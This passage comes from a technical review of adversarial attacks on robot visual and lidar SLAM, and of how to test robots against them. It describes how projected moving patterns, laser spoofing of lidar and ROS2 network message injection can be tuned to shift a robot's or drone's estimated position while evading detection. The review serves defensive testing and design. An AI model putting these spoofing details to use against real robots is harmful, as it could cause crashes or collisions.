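| Campus | NetVLAD | 1.44 m | 1.41 m | 0.57 m | 0.35 m |
| Campus | SALAD | 0.65 m | 0.67 m | 0.38 m | 0.29 m |

With 75% true positives and 25% false positives, the mean error fell by roughly half. The median barely changed, at 10 to 20 centimetres, because most position estimates were already good. At this setting, the detector made large errors less frequent, but the largest remained about 35 metres in the office and 81 metres on the campus.

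Much of this gain comes from choosing the right speed. The 75% detector raises an alarm on 30% of images at the safe speed (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25) and on 60% at the unsafe speed. Ten images at each speed are enough to pick the right one about nine times in ten. A detector with equal true- and false-positive rates raises alarms at the same rate at both speeds, so it can't help choose between them.

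A robot also counted as lost if attacks hit more than a set share of its images. With the limit at 50%, robots without a detector completed between 75% and 95% of the runs, and robots with any of the simulated detectors completed all of them. With the limit at 33%, robots without a detector completed only 10% to 20%, while robots whose detector had a true-positive rate above 60% typically completed every run.

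The result depends on how often attacks occur. At a fixed speed, attacks hit 40% of all images, so two-thirds of the 75% detector's alarms are real. If attacks hit one image in 10,000, only about one alarm in 3,300 would be real, and the robot would start testing its speeds about once every 40 clean images. The simulated detector's errors are independent, so it almost never misses the same poster 20 times in a row, as a real detector might. The experiment shows what a detector could achieve when attacks are frequent and the robot can avoid them by changing its behaviour.

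In a separate test, the researchers used the fast gradient sign method to alter street images to make the recognition network MixVPR fail. The share of images for which it found the right place fell from 86% to 25%. The same images also lowered the share for two other networks, from 85% to 68% for SALAD and from 68% to 46% for NetVLAD. The researchers suspect that such changes may be harder for detectors to spot than random ones because the resulting features look more natural.

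### Comparing the camera with other sensors

A sensor that does not depend on the camera image can reveal a false motion even when the pattern that caused it is unknown. Each sensor detects some false motions and misses others.

| Sensor | False motion it can contradict | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gyroscope | a turn that did not happen | a false shift without a turn, or a very slow false turn |
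| Accelerometer | a sudden start, stop or jump, or a false tilt | steady false motion in a straight line |
| Wheel odometry | movement while the wheels are still, or a stop while they turn | errors smaller than those from wheel slip or wear |
| Lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) | a shift caused by a flat printed pattern | confusion between places with the same shape |
| Satellite positioning | a jump to a distant place, or a large accumulated drift | errors of a few metres, and anything indoors |

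Xu and colleagues' moving projection shifted the estimated position of a waiting robot. Wheel odometry would have contradicted the shift because the wheels were not turning. An accelerometer might have revealed the start of the false motion but not its continuation, because it gives the same reading at rest and at constant speed. Wheel odometry would also have contradicted ORB-SLAM2's map when it showed a moving car stopping after 35 metres. Odometry can even contradict the much larger jump caused by a false loop closure, unless the robot has driven far since its last true loop closure.

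Slow drift is harder to catch. If the software raises an alarm only when the speeds from visual SLAM and the wheels differ by more than 0.2 metres per second, a false motion of 0.1 metres per second never triggers it but adds up to 6 metres in a minute. Comparing the distances travelled over that minute would reveal the drift, because at a speed of 1 metre per second and with 1% odometry error, the wheels would be off by only 0.6 metres. But an attacker who keeps the drift below 1% of the distance can hide it within the odometry error, and the position is then wrong by up to 10 metres after a kilometre.

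Inertial sensors work best for short checks. Fukunaga and Sugawara, in *Random Spoofing Attack against LiDAR-Based Scan Matching SLAM*, cite an error of about 2 metres after 30 seconds for even a highly accurate inertial sensor. If a constant measurement bias causes this error, the error grows with the square of time, from about 6 centimetres after 5 seconds to 8 metres after a minute. Systems that combine a camera with an inertial sensor usually estimate this bias partly from the images. A slow false motion in the images can then distort the bias estimate and make the two sensors appear to agree. A cross-check therefore needs inertial or wheel data that the camera has not corrected.

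Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, built a cross-check of this kind for lidar SLAM. Their ISD-SLAM compares the heading and speed from SLAM with those from inertial and wheel sensors and combines the two differences into one score:

$$D=w_{\mathrm{ori}}E_{\mathrm{orientation}}+w_{\mathrm{speed}}E_{\mathrm{speed}}$$

The researchers chose the weights and the alarm threshold in simulation. When $D$ exceeds the threshold, the software discards the SLAM position and relies on dead reckoning, which adds up the robot's own measured movements. When the attack ends, it restarts SLAM and attaches the new path to the old one. The researchers report a detection accuracy of more than 90%. Because the method needs only SLAM's output, it should also work with a camera, but as described above, it misses false motion slow enough to keep $D$ below the threshold.

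### When the second sensor is also deceived

A printed picture does not change the shape of a wall, so lidar seems a good complement to a camera. But an attacker can use another laser to make the lidar register points that do not exist or miss points that do.

*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) reports a road test in which a laser beside the road interfered with the lidar of a passing vehicle. All three localisation programs tested got the vehicle's position wrong by more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane. The vehicle used lidar alone, without inertial or satellite data. The researchers chose the location by calculating where the points that determine the vehicle's position lie mostly in one direction, as they often do in open areas.

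The 2026 attack also worked in city streets and indoor spaces, where surrounding buildings and walls usually keep lidar SLAM accurate. The false points form a wall that moves back and forth in steps small enough for the software to accept the points as matches. In a real-world test, the attack disrupted FAST-LIO2 even though that system merges lidar data with data from an inertial sensor. ISD-SLAM uses inertial data successfully by keeping the lidar and inertial estimates separate, because comparing them directly can reveal a disagreement that merging can hide.

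Fukunaga and Sugawara showed in simulation that an error in a car's estimated position can appear after the attack has ended. The lidar received false points while the car drove 5 metres, but the estimated position began to leave the true path only afterwards and was 5 metres off after about 125 metres. The false points lay behind the car, outside the area that its object detector monitored. The attack distorted the map mainly in the vertical direction, making a downhill road appear flat or, after longer attacks, uphill. They suggest that a simple tilt sensor could detect this, or that a camera could be used to check the lidar. They assumed that the car had no usable inertial or satellite data. A drift of 5 metres in 125 is 4%, which good odometry would probably have detected.

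An attacker can also change the data without a laser. In *SLACK*, Kumar, Vattikonda and colleagues (2025) trained a network to add a small number of false points to lidar scans. They report that this severely degraded navigation and maps without reducing scan quality, so a check on scan quality might not detect the attack.

In *LiDAR Spoofing for Compromising SLAM on ROS2*, Schaefer, Lam and colleagues attacked a robot through its network. ROS2, a widely used software framework for robots, lets other devices on the network read and replace sensor messages unless its optional security features are enabled. A crude version of the attack caused error warnings and an obvious rise in network traffic. A subtler version kept the normal timing of the scans and the usual variation of each laser beam, so that simple threshold checks would accept them. Small changes to the measured distances accumulated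 into a drift of 2% to 5% and map errors of 5 to 10 metres. An attacker with this access might also falsify the wheel and inertial data, so comparing sensors does not remove the need to secure the network.

A roadside attacker could defeat a comparison between camera and lidar only by making both show the same false motion at the same time. None of these studies attempted that, and it is probably much harder than deceiving either sensor alone. But the two sensors can agree on a false position even without an attacker. Two floors with identical corridors match in both appearance and shape, so the lidar data would support the camera's false loop closure. Xu and colleagues add that combining sensors helps only if most of them work correctly. A disagreement between two sensors shows that something is wrong, but a third is usually needed to tell which one to trust.

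### Choosing features at random

Xu and colleagues also suggest a defence within the SLAM software. Their attacks rely on predicting which features the software will use, so they propose two ways to make that choice partly random, though they tested neither.

In one version, the software picks at random among several high-scoring candidates for each map point instead of always taking the best. This could help against repeated patterns. Suppose 150 matches on a sheet of dots have all slipped to the right-hand neighbour, and each search area contains nine dots. A random choice would spread these matches over nine positions, with about 17 on each, so 120 correct matches elsewhere would determine the pose. It would not help against a projected picture that moves as a whole, because each detail in the picture has one clearly best match. It would also introduce errors on untampered walls, where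 the second-best candidate is usually wrong. Xu and colleagues accept that this version makes SLAM less robust.

The other version passes only a random selection of the matches to the optimisation, which does not change the expected share of false matches. With 120 correct matches and 150 false ones, a random half would contain a correct majority in only about 3% of frames. Random selection could even help a weaker attack. An attacker with 115 false matches against 120 correct ones would lose if the software used every match, but would have the majority in about 37% of random halves.

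Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fewer matches also make tracking loss more likely. In the highway frame where they forced a relocalisation, nine valid pairs were too few. Keeping a random half of the original 16 would have left eight, so the defence could have caused the failure even without an attack.

Dividing the matches by image region might be more useful. The software could compute one pose from the left half of the image and another from the right. A poster confined to one side would make the two poses inconsistent, even if its false matches outnumbered the correct ones. However, each half would give a less accurate pose than the whole image, and the comparison would fail if altered surfaces filled the view.

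## Testing a visual SLAM system against adversarial scenes

Xu and colleagues never ran their random-selection defence, and Chen and colleagues never tried theirs on posters built to evade it. Published results also come from other people's robots, cameras and buildings. An operator therefore has to test the actual robot, in an order that gives every test a baseline:

1. State what the attacker knows and can alter.
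2. Record clean runs, many times over.
3. Test matching, place recognition and the back-end separately.
4. Test the whole robot while it steers by its own position estimate.
5. Repeat the tests with the defences on, and then with an attack adapted to them.

### The threat and the clean baseline

Which results are relevant depends on what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. If the attacker is a visitor who can hang things on walls, the noise that Gkeka and colleagues calculated separately for each recorded frame is weak evidence of the danger, because a poster can't change from frame to frame. Tests with real robots don't always involve physical attacks. Li and Shang, for example, injected their disturbance into the software. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* adds that physical attacks are generally easier to notice but can be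 easier to carry out.

Clean runs need repeating because most visual SLAM systems give slightly different results each time they process the same recording. *VSLAM-LAB* (2025), a framework for comparing visual SLAM systems, plots how many runs stay below each error threshold. If nine runs have an error of 0.1 metres and one has an error of 2 metres, the median is 0.1 metres and does not reflect the bad run, but the curve stays at nine runs until the threshold reaches 2 metres.

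Rajule, Neelamagam and Bera (2026), in *Confidently Lost*, got identical paths every time they ran MASt3R-SLAM on the same hardware with its evaluation settings. Twenty replays of a system this repeatable give no more information than one. But a different power mode on the robot's computer changed the number of keyframes in three of six runs, in one case by 43%. The tester should therefore use the robot's own computer in its normal power mode, and vary the conditions that change in use, such as the starting point, the speed and the time of day.

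### Testing the parts separately

Testing a system's image matching requires pairs of images taken from measured positions. Each point in one image must then lie on a particular line in the other, called its epipolar line, and a match far from that line is wrong. Rajule and colleagues applied this test to recordings made in near darkness. Between 97% and 100% of the matches that MASt3R-SLAM accepted lay more than 5 pixels from their epipolar lines, compared with at most 1.5% in bright recordings. Among randomly shuffled matches, 97% to 98% lay that far away, so the matches accepted in near darkness were no better than chance.

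The epipolar test can miss mismatches caused by repeated patterns. When a camera moves sideways, the epipolar lines run horizontally, so a point wrongly matched to the next dot on the right still lies on its line. If the tester also knows the depth of each point, for example from a lidar, they can calculate the exact pixel where it should appear and detect the mismatch.

The tester should also record how close the system came to failing. A useful margin is the number of correct matches minus the size of the largest group of false matches that agree on one motion. If a poster produces 100 such false matches in a scene with 120 correct ones, the margin is 20 and the system estimates the right pose. In a corridor with 40 correct matches, the same poster gives a margin of −60. A test that recorded only success or failure in the first scene would not reveal the risk in the corridor.

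A test of place recognition needs pairs of different places in three versions: unaltered, with a new object in one place, and with the same object in both. The version with the object in one place is a control, since it should never produce a loop. The tester should log which check rejected each loop candidate. Khaliq and colleagues found that researchers had blamed candidate retrieval for missed loops that were mainly due to geometric alignment.

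The back-end test needs no images. The tester inserts false loop closures into a recorded pose graph and looks for the largest shift the back-end accepts. The false closures should come in groups that agree with one another, because random ones are easy to reject. The tester should vary the group size and the distance driven since the last true closure, because both affect the largest accepted shift.

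### Testing the whole robot

In a replayed recording, the camera follows the original path whatever position the software computes. When a robot steers by its own estimate, each error changes its path and therefore what its camera sees. This can make an attack worse, as when Chen and colleagues' robot turned towards the corridor wall, or weaken it, because the robot may leave the places from which the poster works. A replay cannot show which will happen.

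*Task-driven SLAM Benchmarking for Robot Navigation* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2024) observes that high accuracy on replayed data does not always carry over to autonomous tasks. In its benchmark, a robot visits a series of waypoints in five consecutive rounds, and a waypoint counts as completed only if the robot reaches it in all five. In a real building, inexpensive cameras above the waypoints read a printed tag on top of the robot, so nobody has to survey the whole site. The simulated scenes include a 260-square-metre warehouse with a 70-metre route.

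Their main measure is precision, which is how closely the robot's stopping points cluster. For $M$ rounds with stopping points $z_j$, whose mean is $\bar z$, and a target $z^*$, precision $E$ and accuracy $e$ are

$$E=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\|z_j-\bar z\|,\qquad e=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\|z_j-z^{*}\|$$

Precision is a useful measure for a service robot that has to return to the same spot every day, but it is a poor measure of an attack. A fixed poster that sends the robot 30 cm left of its target in every round leaves $E$ close to zero, while $e$ is 30 cm. For an adversarial test, the operator should mark the target on the floor and measure from the mark.

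*Closed-Loop Benchmarking of Stereo Visual-Inertial SLAM Systems* (2020) warns that the result of a live run also depends on the sensors, the computer, the robot's motion and the surroundings. All of these must stay the same between the clean and the altered runs. Du and colleagues ran ORB-SLAM3 without an inertial sensor because it would not initialise with one, so their results do not apply to a robot that uses one.

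A SLAM system is easy to test while the robot stands still, because the true motion is zero. Any motion the software estimates is an error, so the tester needs no other reference. *Learning to Segment Dynamic Objects using SLAM Outliers* (2020) includes recordings in which the camera stands still and a nearby object starts to move. Xu and colleagues exploited this situation with a moving projection.

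### Defences and adapted attacks

The tester turns the defence on and repeats the clean runs first, because a defence may cause missed loops, false alarms or extra computing time. The tester then repeats the attacked runs and finally runs an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, by an attacker who uses knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat statement. If the developers change the defence, the tester needs a new adaptive attack.

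Developers often test their own defences too gently. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen published defences for neural networks, although the developers had tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, so a standard set of attacks cannot replace a tester who studies the particular defence. The tester should get the working code. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) mentions an earlier review in which rebuilding defences took five times longer than testing them.

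The 2019 paper also contains a checklist of common flaws, with the caution that a completely ineffective defence could still satisfy every item. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) applies the list to its own defence. One item is to verify that the adaptive attack does more damage than simpler ones, such as a random search. If it doesn't, the attack is probably badly made and has not seriously tested the defence. A plain chessboard beat most of Pao and colleagues' optimised patterns against SuperPoint, which is a warning of this kind.

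The way the tester combines several attacks can also hide a weakness. Let $f(a,x)$ be 1 if the robot stays within its limits at place $x$ under attack $a$, and 0 if it does not. The obvious summary is the success rate under the most damaging single attack, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends taking the worst attack for each case and then averaging:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\min_{a} f(a,x)\quad\text{instead of}\quad\min_{a}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} f(a,x)$$

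Suppose a poster, a moving object and an obstacle each defeat the robot at three of ten places, with no overlap. The robot survives each attack at 70% of the places, but an attacker who can choose among the three defeats it at nine of the ten, so the survival rate should be reported as 10%.

### SLAM Adversarial Lab

*SLAM Adversarial Lab*, by Hefny, Dantu and Ko, is a framework that adds weather, camera faults and video problems to existing recordings. Where possible, it expresses severity in physical units, such as millimetres of rain per hour or metres of visibility, so that an operator can compare a result with a weather report. The fog model shows how this works. It computes the brightness of a pixel as

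$$I=J\,t+A(1-t),\qquad t=e^{-\beta d},\qquad \beta=\frac{3.912}{V}$$

where $J$ is the brightness in clear air, $A$ the brightness of the fog, $d$ the distance to the object and $V$ the visibility. With a visibility of 50 metres, an object 10 metres away keeps 46% of its contrast and one 50 metres away keeps 2%. Fog therefore removes distant features first, which a uniform loss of contrast would not do.

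The framework can also search for the severity at which a system fails. The user sets a range and a failure limit, which in the reported tests was an error above 1.5 metres. The software tests both ends of the range, then the middle, and keeps halving the interval between a pass and a failure. For ORB-SLAM3 on a KITTI drive turned into a foggy night, the search took eight trials to place the boundary between 24 metres of visibility, where the error was 0.30 metres, and 21 metres, where it was 28.3 metres. A sweep in equal steps would have needed 37 trials.

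Such a search assumes that a single boundary separates passes from failures. That isn't always true, since Thomas and colleagues found that DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 to 87.9 metres as simulated rain grew heavier. A few extra trials on the passing side would guard against this.

In a test of the features alone, ORB tracking held at 50 mm of rain per hour and failed at 200 mm. The complete ORB-SLAM3, with a stereo camera, kept tracking at 200 mm per hour, and its error rose only from 13 to 17 cm over 200 frames. Hefny and colleagues do not explain the difference, though the two tests used different software around the features. SuperPoint's features also survived the heaviest rain, with tracks about a third shorter. Both tests are needed because the feature test revealed a weakness that did not show in the complete system, but by itself would have wrongly predicted that the complete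 system would fail.

Weather tests do not replace adversarial tests, because none of the framework's built-in effects creates false matches that agree with one another. ORB-SLAM3 could pass every rain test and still accept a false loop closure between two copies of a whiteboard. Users could add a copied object as a new effect and search for the size at which the system fails, but the framework's developers have not done this.

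### Results that look better or worse than they are

Average error can understate the effect of an attack if it excludes failed runs. *Visual-Inertial SLAM for Unstructured Outdoor Environments* (2024) counts a run as failed if it has valid poses for less than 80% of the recording or fewer than one pose per second, and leaves failed runs out of the error. This is sensible only if the failure rate is reported beside the error. Suppose ten clean runs average 0.20 metres of error, and under attack six runs lose tracking while the other four average 0.25 metres. The reported error rises by only 25%, even though most runs failed. A system that stops early may also have skipped the hardest part of the route, as *Learning to Segment Dynamic Objects using SLAM Outliers* points out.

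*Robust SLAM Systems* (2021) uses the Correct Rate of Tracking, the share of the whole recording during which the system has a pose within set error limits. This metric handles lost tracking better, but it gives the same score to a robot that is lost 10% of the time and one that reports a wrong pose without warning 10% of the time. For a security test, the tester should report separately the shares of time in which the pose was correct, missing, and wrong without warning.

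Rajule and colleagues describe an extreme case of the last kind. MASt3R-SLAM processed 1,605 frames of a dark room, reported no error and stored only seven keyframes. The system accepts a match when the network's two predictions of the scene's shape agree to within 10 cm, and in the dark the network produced the same false shape twice. Because the matches looked good, the system rarely stored new keyframes. Trajectory error computed over the keyframes does not distinguish this seven-keyframe map from a complete one, so the tester should also report how much of the route the map covers.

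A percentage increase in error can make a system with a poor clean baseline look robust. In the heaviest rain, the error of S3PO-GS, a system that builds a dense 3D model from a single camera, rose by 23%, from 1.10 to 1.35 metres, while that of ORB-SLAM3 rose by 31%, from 0.13 to 0.17 metres. S3PO-GS had the smaller percentage increase but about eight times the error. Conversely, if the clean error is very small, an attack can multiply it by five without any practical effect. Reporting the clean error and the error under attack in metres avoids both problems.

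Testing with patches pasted into recorded images can overstate or understate an attack's effect. The attack probably looks stronger than it would be with a real object, which has glare and printing errors. If the pasting software shifts the patch by 2 pixels from one frame to the next, the patch seems to move, and the pasting itself causes part of the SLAM system's error. Testers can measure that part by pasting in a harmless picture of the same size in the same way.

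### How many runs are enough

The arithmetic behind the detector's false-alarm rate also applies to failed runs. After $n$ independent runs without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A robot that fails almost half the time could still complete five perfect rounds, as in Du and colleagues' benchmark. Xu and colleagues used twenty runs for each condition. Even if all twenty succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, or 473 runs if one fails. If the developers fix the fault after that failure, the count restarts at zero because the earlier runs tested different software.

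The figure applies only to the conditions tested, and an attacker does not choose conditions at random. Suppose a route has 300 places where someone could hang a poster, and the attack works at one of them. A random sample of 20 places will miss it 93% of the time, but an attacker with a recording of the route can search for it. The tester should also search, using the component tests to find the weakest places, and do the repeated runs there.

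### A warehouse robot

One example is a cart that carries goods between aisles 3 metres apart, using ORB-SLAM3 with a stereo camera and wheel odometry. The threat statement might describe a temporary worker who knows the route and the software, and who can hang up notices, place ordinary objects and park a trolley, but cannot reach the cart's computer or network. All the limits in the table are illustrative, and a real operator would derive them from the aisle width and the harm a collision could do.

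| Test | Measure | Illustrative pass limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 clean runs at different times of day | largest position error; share of time without a pose | 10 cm; 1% |
| Dim light and a dirty lens | severity at which the error exceeds 10 cm | worse than any condition seen in a year |
| Matching at the ten weakest places, with patterned and moving objects | correct matches minus the largest agreeing false group | at least 30 |
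| The 50 most similar pairs of places, with the same notice in both | false loops accepted | none |
| Groups of 1 to 20 agreeing false loops added to a recorded map | largest shift accepted | 1.5 m, half the distance between aisles |
| Cart waiting while a nearby object moves | motion reported in one minute | 5 cm |
| Live runs past altered scenes at the three weakest places | errors above 15 cm without a warning | none in 299 runs at each place |
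| Clean runs with the defence on | false stops | one per shift |
| Live runs with the defence on and an adapted attack | errors above 15 cm without a warning | none in 299 runs at each place |

The cart would probably fail the back-end test. With the odometry from the earlier corridor example, twelve false loops that agree on a 1.5-metre shift can outweigh eight true ones once the cart has driven about 6 metres since its last reliable position. The operator would learn this in an afternoon from a recorded map, before hanging any notices, and could then look for another way to keep false loops out.

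The live runs take much longer. If the cart needs one minute for a 60-metre test loop and another to return to the start, 299 runs take about 10 hours at each place. Testing three places therefore takes 30 hours without the defence and another 30 with it. A cart that passes the test could still pose a real risk. If it drives past an altered place 30 times a day, with a 1% chance of failure each time, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once on the first day. To reduce that daily chance to 1%, the failure rate would have to be about 0.03% each time, and demonstrating that would take about 9,000 runs without a failure.

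## Deciding what a robot may do on a visual position alone

No practical number of test runs can rule out that the warehouse cart will someday follow a false position. The operator therefore also has to decide how fast, how far and how close to walls the cart may drive when it locates itself by camera alone. These limits depend on how the navigation software turns a position into a movement.

### From a wrong position to a wrong movement

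A planner chooses a route across the map, and a controller steers the robot back whenever the position from SLAM leaves the route. In a simple controller, the robot's sideways speed is proportional to the gap that the software sees:

$$\dot x=-k\,(x+b-r)$$

Here $x$ is the robot's true sideways position, $b$ the error in the estimate, $r$ the position that the route requires, and $k$ how strongly the controller reacts. If the estimate is 30 cm too far to the left, the controller steers until the estimate lies on the route, and the robot then drives 30 cm to the right of the route.

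If the error grows at a steady rate $d$, the visible gap settles at $d/k$. Suppose the controller's gain $k$ is 1 per second and the estimate drifts by 0.1 metres per second. The software measures a constant gap of 10 cm, which looks like slightly loose steering, but after a minute the robot is 5.9 metres from its route. A rule that stops the robot when the gap reaches half a metre would catch a false loop closure that moves the estimate 5 metres at once, but not this drift. A smooth false drift can therefore be more dangerous than lost tracking, because the software can detect lost tracking.

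A false position makes a robot misplace the obstacles it knows only from its stored map, such as stairs, loading bays and forbidden zones. If its position is off by 2 metres, it misplaces the top of the stairs by 2 metres. A wall that a scanner measures 1 metre ahead is still 1 metre ahead, whatever position the robot has estimated.

### How little error a corridor allows

A robot 0.6 metres wide in the middle of a corridor 2 metres wide has 0.7 metres on each side. If its estimated heading is wrong by a constant angle $\theta$ and it computes its position from that heading, it drives in a straight line towards the wall and reaches it after

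$$s=\frac{0.7}{\tan\theta}$$

A constant heading error of 4.7 degrees uses up the clearance in 8.5 metres, and an error of 1 degree does so in 40 metres. If the heading is right at first and the error grows by 1 degree per metre, the robot touches the wall after about 9 metres. Chen and colleagues' robot turned towards the wall during an 8.5-metre drive in a corridor of the same width.

### Phantom Path

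Ebine and colleagues tried to trace the whole chain from a false image to a false movement. Their Phantom Path attack targets an indoor drone, such as one on a security patrol, that navigates with ORB-SLAM3. An attacker who knows the route projects a looping video of a pattern that moves steadily in one direction. The software treats the pattern as part of a fixed scene and estimates that the drone is moving the opposite way.

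The researchers compared an irregular black-and-white pattern, an artistic pattern and a checkerboard. The corner detector found about 11,400 corners per frame in the irregular pattern and 1,600 in the artistic one, yet both worked about equally well with a real camera, probably because ORB-SLAM keeps only about 1,000 corners per frame. The detector found no corners in the checkerboard, and ORB-SLAM3 usually did not start. A FAST corner needs nine consecutive pixels, on a circle of 16, that are all brighter or all darker than the centre. Where four squares meet, each covers only about four of the 16, so none forms a long enough run. The chessboard that disrupted SuperPoint in Pao and colleagues' tests is therefore almost useless against ORB features.

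In the first tests, the camera stood still in front of a screen for 30 seconds, first in simulation and then in a real room with a projector. The table shows how far the estimated position moved with the irregular pattern.

| Distance to screen | Screen's share of the view (simulated) | Shift, simulated | Shift, real camera at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 103% | 124.7 m | 231.1 m |
| 0.9 m | 81% | 114.9 m | 204.1 m |
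| 1.0 m | 66% | 96.8 m | 199.8 m |
| 1.1 m | 54% | 81.0 m | 176.9 m |
| 1.2 m | 46% | 12.7 m (tracking lost) | 162.2 m |
| 1.3 m | 39% | 18.3 m (tracking lost) | 152.3 m |

The largest shift, 251.7 metres, came from the artistic pattern at night. Ebine and colleagues conclude that the attack may weaken once the screen fills less than about half of the view. They found no such limit with the real camera in this range, which they attribute to it capturing more of the screen than the simulated camera did.

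The reported distances may not be in true metres. The pattern moved across the screen in the same way each time, so a system that knew how far away the screen was would report about the same shift at every distance. But the reported shift shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the screen's distance, as it would with a single camera that cannot determine absolute size. Ebine and colleagues do not state whether the software used depth. Taken at face value, 252 metres in 30 seconds is a speed of 8.4 metres per second. A drone would have to accelerate to reach that speed, but an inertial sensor would record no such acceleration during the attack.

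The end-to-end test took place only in simulation. In a virtual warehouse, a drone took off 60 metres from a screen and followed waypoints at a height of 3 metres, using ORB-SLAM3's position estimates to steer. The video on the screen moved downwards, so the estimated height rose and the controller made the drone descend. With a screen 9 metres high and 12 metres wide, the drone sank by about 70 metres, or about 60 according to the paper's conclusion. Smaller screens produced smaller drops.

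The simulated drone sank by 70 metres from a flying height of 3 metres, so the simulated floor evidently did not stop it. The useful result is that the drop exceeded the flying height, which in a real building would mean a crash. Even in the clean flight, without any video, ORB-SLAM3's position was off by several metres. The drone's flight model was simplified, and Ebine and colleagues acknowledge that the steering method is not widely used and that commercial drones may have filters or other sensors that weaken the attack. They report one figure per condition, with no spread between runs.

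The paper's title marks it as work in progress, and the researchers planned tests on commercial drones. They claim the first end-to-end evaluation of an attack on a drone with visual SLAM. The claim is narrow because Nemcovsky and colleagues had already let false odometry steer a simulated drone. Zhang and Mori, in *DAP*, also misled feature-based odometry with a moving pattern in simulation. Mori worked on both this paper and *DAP*, so the two studies are not independent.

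Ebine and colleagues propose two defences without testing them. One is to add inertial and lidar data, although they note that a lidar's weight shortens flight time. The other is to remove moving objects from the images. If a screen fills most of the view, removing it would leave few corners and the drone would probably lose tracking, but that is still better than drifting unnoticed.

### Error bounds and why an attacker breaks them

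Aviation has a standard way to decide whether a satellite position is good enough to use. The receiver calculates a protection level, a distance that the true error should exceed only with a tiny probability, of the order of one in ten million per landing approach. Each manoeuvre has an alert limit, the largest error that is still safe. When the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system warns the crew within seconds and they stop relying on it. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the protection level for one in ten million is

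$$PL = 5.33\,\sigma$$

The same test works for a robot. Suppose the operator in the corridor example reserves 20 of the 70 cm for imprecise steering and braking, which leaves an alert limit of 50 cm. With a standard deviation of 5 cm, the protection level is 27 cm and the robot may drive. With a standard deviation of 10 cm, the protection level is 53 cm and the robot has to slow down, stop or get a better position estimate.

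The protection level is reliable only if the errors follow the assumed model, and in an altered scene they do not. In the earlier example, 150 false matches all shift by 10 pixels, and the software accepts them instead of the correct ones. With points 5 metres away, the position is wrong by 10 cm. If the software assumes that each match has an independent error of about 1 pixel, it calculates a standard deviation of 1 cm divided by the square root of 150, or 0.8 mm. The protection level is then about 4 mm, and more false matches would make it smaller still.

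Checks for faulty measurements have a similar weakness. Suppose a natural fault occurs on one trip in 10,000 and the check misses one fault in 1,000. The chance of an undetected fault is one in ten million per trip. If an attacker has prepared the scene so that a fault is certain, and has chosen a pattern that the check misses half the time, the chance on that trip is one in two.

A bound that does not depend on the camera is more reliable. Suppose the robot leaves a charging dock with its position known to within 5 cm, and its wheel odometry error never exceeds 1% of the distance driven. After $s$ metres, the true position lies within $B = 0.05 + 0.01s$ of the wheel estimate. The software can let the camera correct the position inside that range but never outside it. An attacker can push the estimate to one edge while the robot is at the other, so the worst error is $2B$. To keep this error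 within 0.5 metres, the robot needs a new trusted position every 20 metres, for example from a mechanical stop or a marker in the floor. Installing these costs money, and the bound fails if a wheel slips on a wet floor.

### What the robot can do instead

Independent obstacle sensing protects people and walls even when the robot's estimated position is wrong, because a scanner or bumper can cut the motors without using the map. At 1 metre per second, with half a second to react and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 1 metre to stop. If it approaches a corridor wall at 4.7 degrees, it gets only 8 cm closer to the wall while stopping, so a scanner that reacts at 20 cm is enough. A wall straight ahead requires the full metre. The robot can still deliver to the wrong shelf or enter a forbidden zone. Some layouts also need a smaller scanning area in tight spots, and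 if the software chooses that area from the estimated position, a false position can weaken the protection. Obstacle sensing also adds hardware expense and causes extra stops in narrow aisles.

Speed limits make collisions milder and shorten the stopping distance, to about 20 cm at 0.3 metres per second. They also slow the work, and they can help an attacker whose pattern moves, because a slower robot is exposed for longer. If a projected picture causes 0.1 metres of drift per second along 5 metres of wall, a robot drifts 0.5 metres at 1 metre per second and 1.7 metres at 0.3. Malone and colleagues' robot chose its speed by comparing alarm rates, which works whether slowing down helps or hurts, if its detector works.

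A robot can also delay loop closures. It records a candidate loop but keeps steering by the old map until it has more evidence, such as a match over the next 20 metres of the route. This can expose a copied poster, which soon leaves the view, but not an identical corridor on another floor, which keeps matching as a true return would. Drift continues during the delay, and at 0.5% of the distance travelled it uses up the corridor's 0.7-metre margin after 140 metres.

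If a false loop has already entered the map, the operator can restore a copy from before the error, but this also removes every legitimate update made since that copy. To find when the error entered, the operator can check saved copies against measured reference points. With a copy from each of the last 30 days, a binary search finds the first bad one in at most five checks. The robot also needs a trusted starting position, because restoring the map does not show where the robot is.

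Stopping is usually safe for a cart, though a stopped cart can block an aisle or a fire exit. An attacker could also trigger stops to halt the fleet. Stopping is harder for a drone because it must estimate its own movement to hover, and if it relies on a camera facing a moving pattern, it drifts with the pattern. If the ground below is clear, the drone could land using a downward-facing distance sensor, which would avoid the false height in Phantom Path.

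Human takeover works best when the robot has already stopped. If a robot moves at 1 metre per second and hits the wall after 8.5 metres, an operator who needs 10 seconds to notice and understand an alarm will react too late. The remote screen can also mislead the operator, because it shows the robot in the middle of the corridor. The operator needs live video and the raw wheel readings beside the map, and there must be enough staff to watch them.

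### Incidents outside the laboratory

The attacks described so far were carried out in experiments, not on robots in ordinary service. In a better-known demonstration, reported by SciTechDaily, researchers showed that fake lane markings projected onto a road by a drone could guide a car's autopilot into the opposite lane. Ben Nassi, who led the work, said the car industry was not taking this type of attack into account. The attack fooled the car's lane and object recognition, not SLAM.

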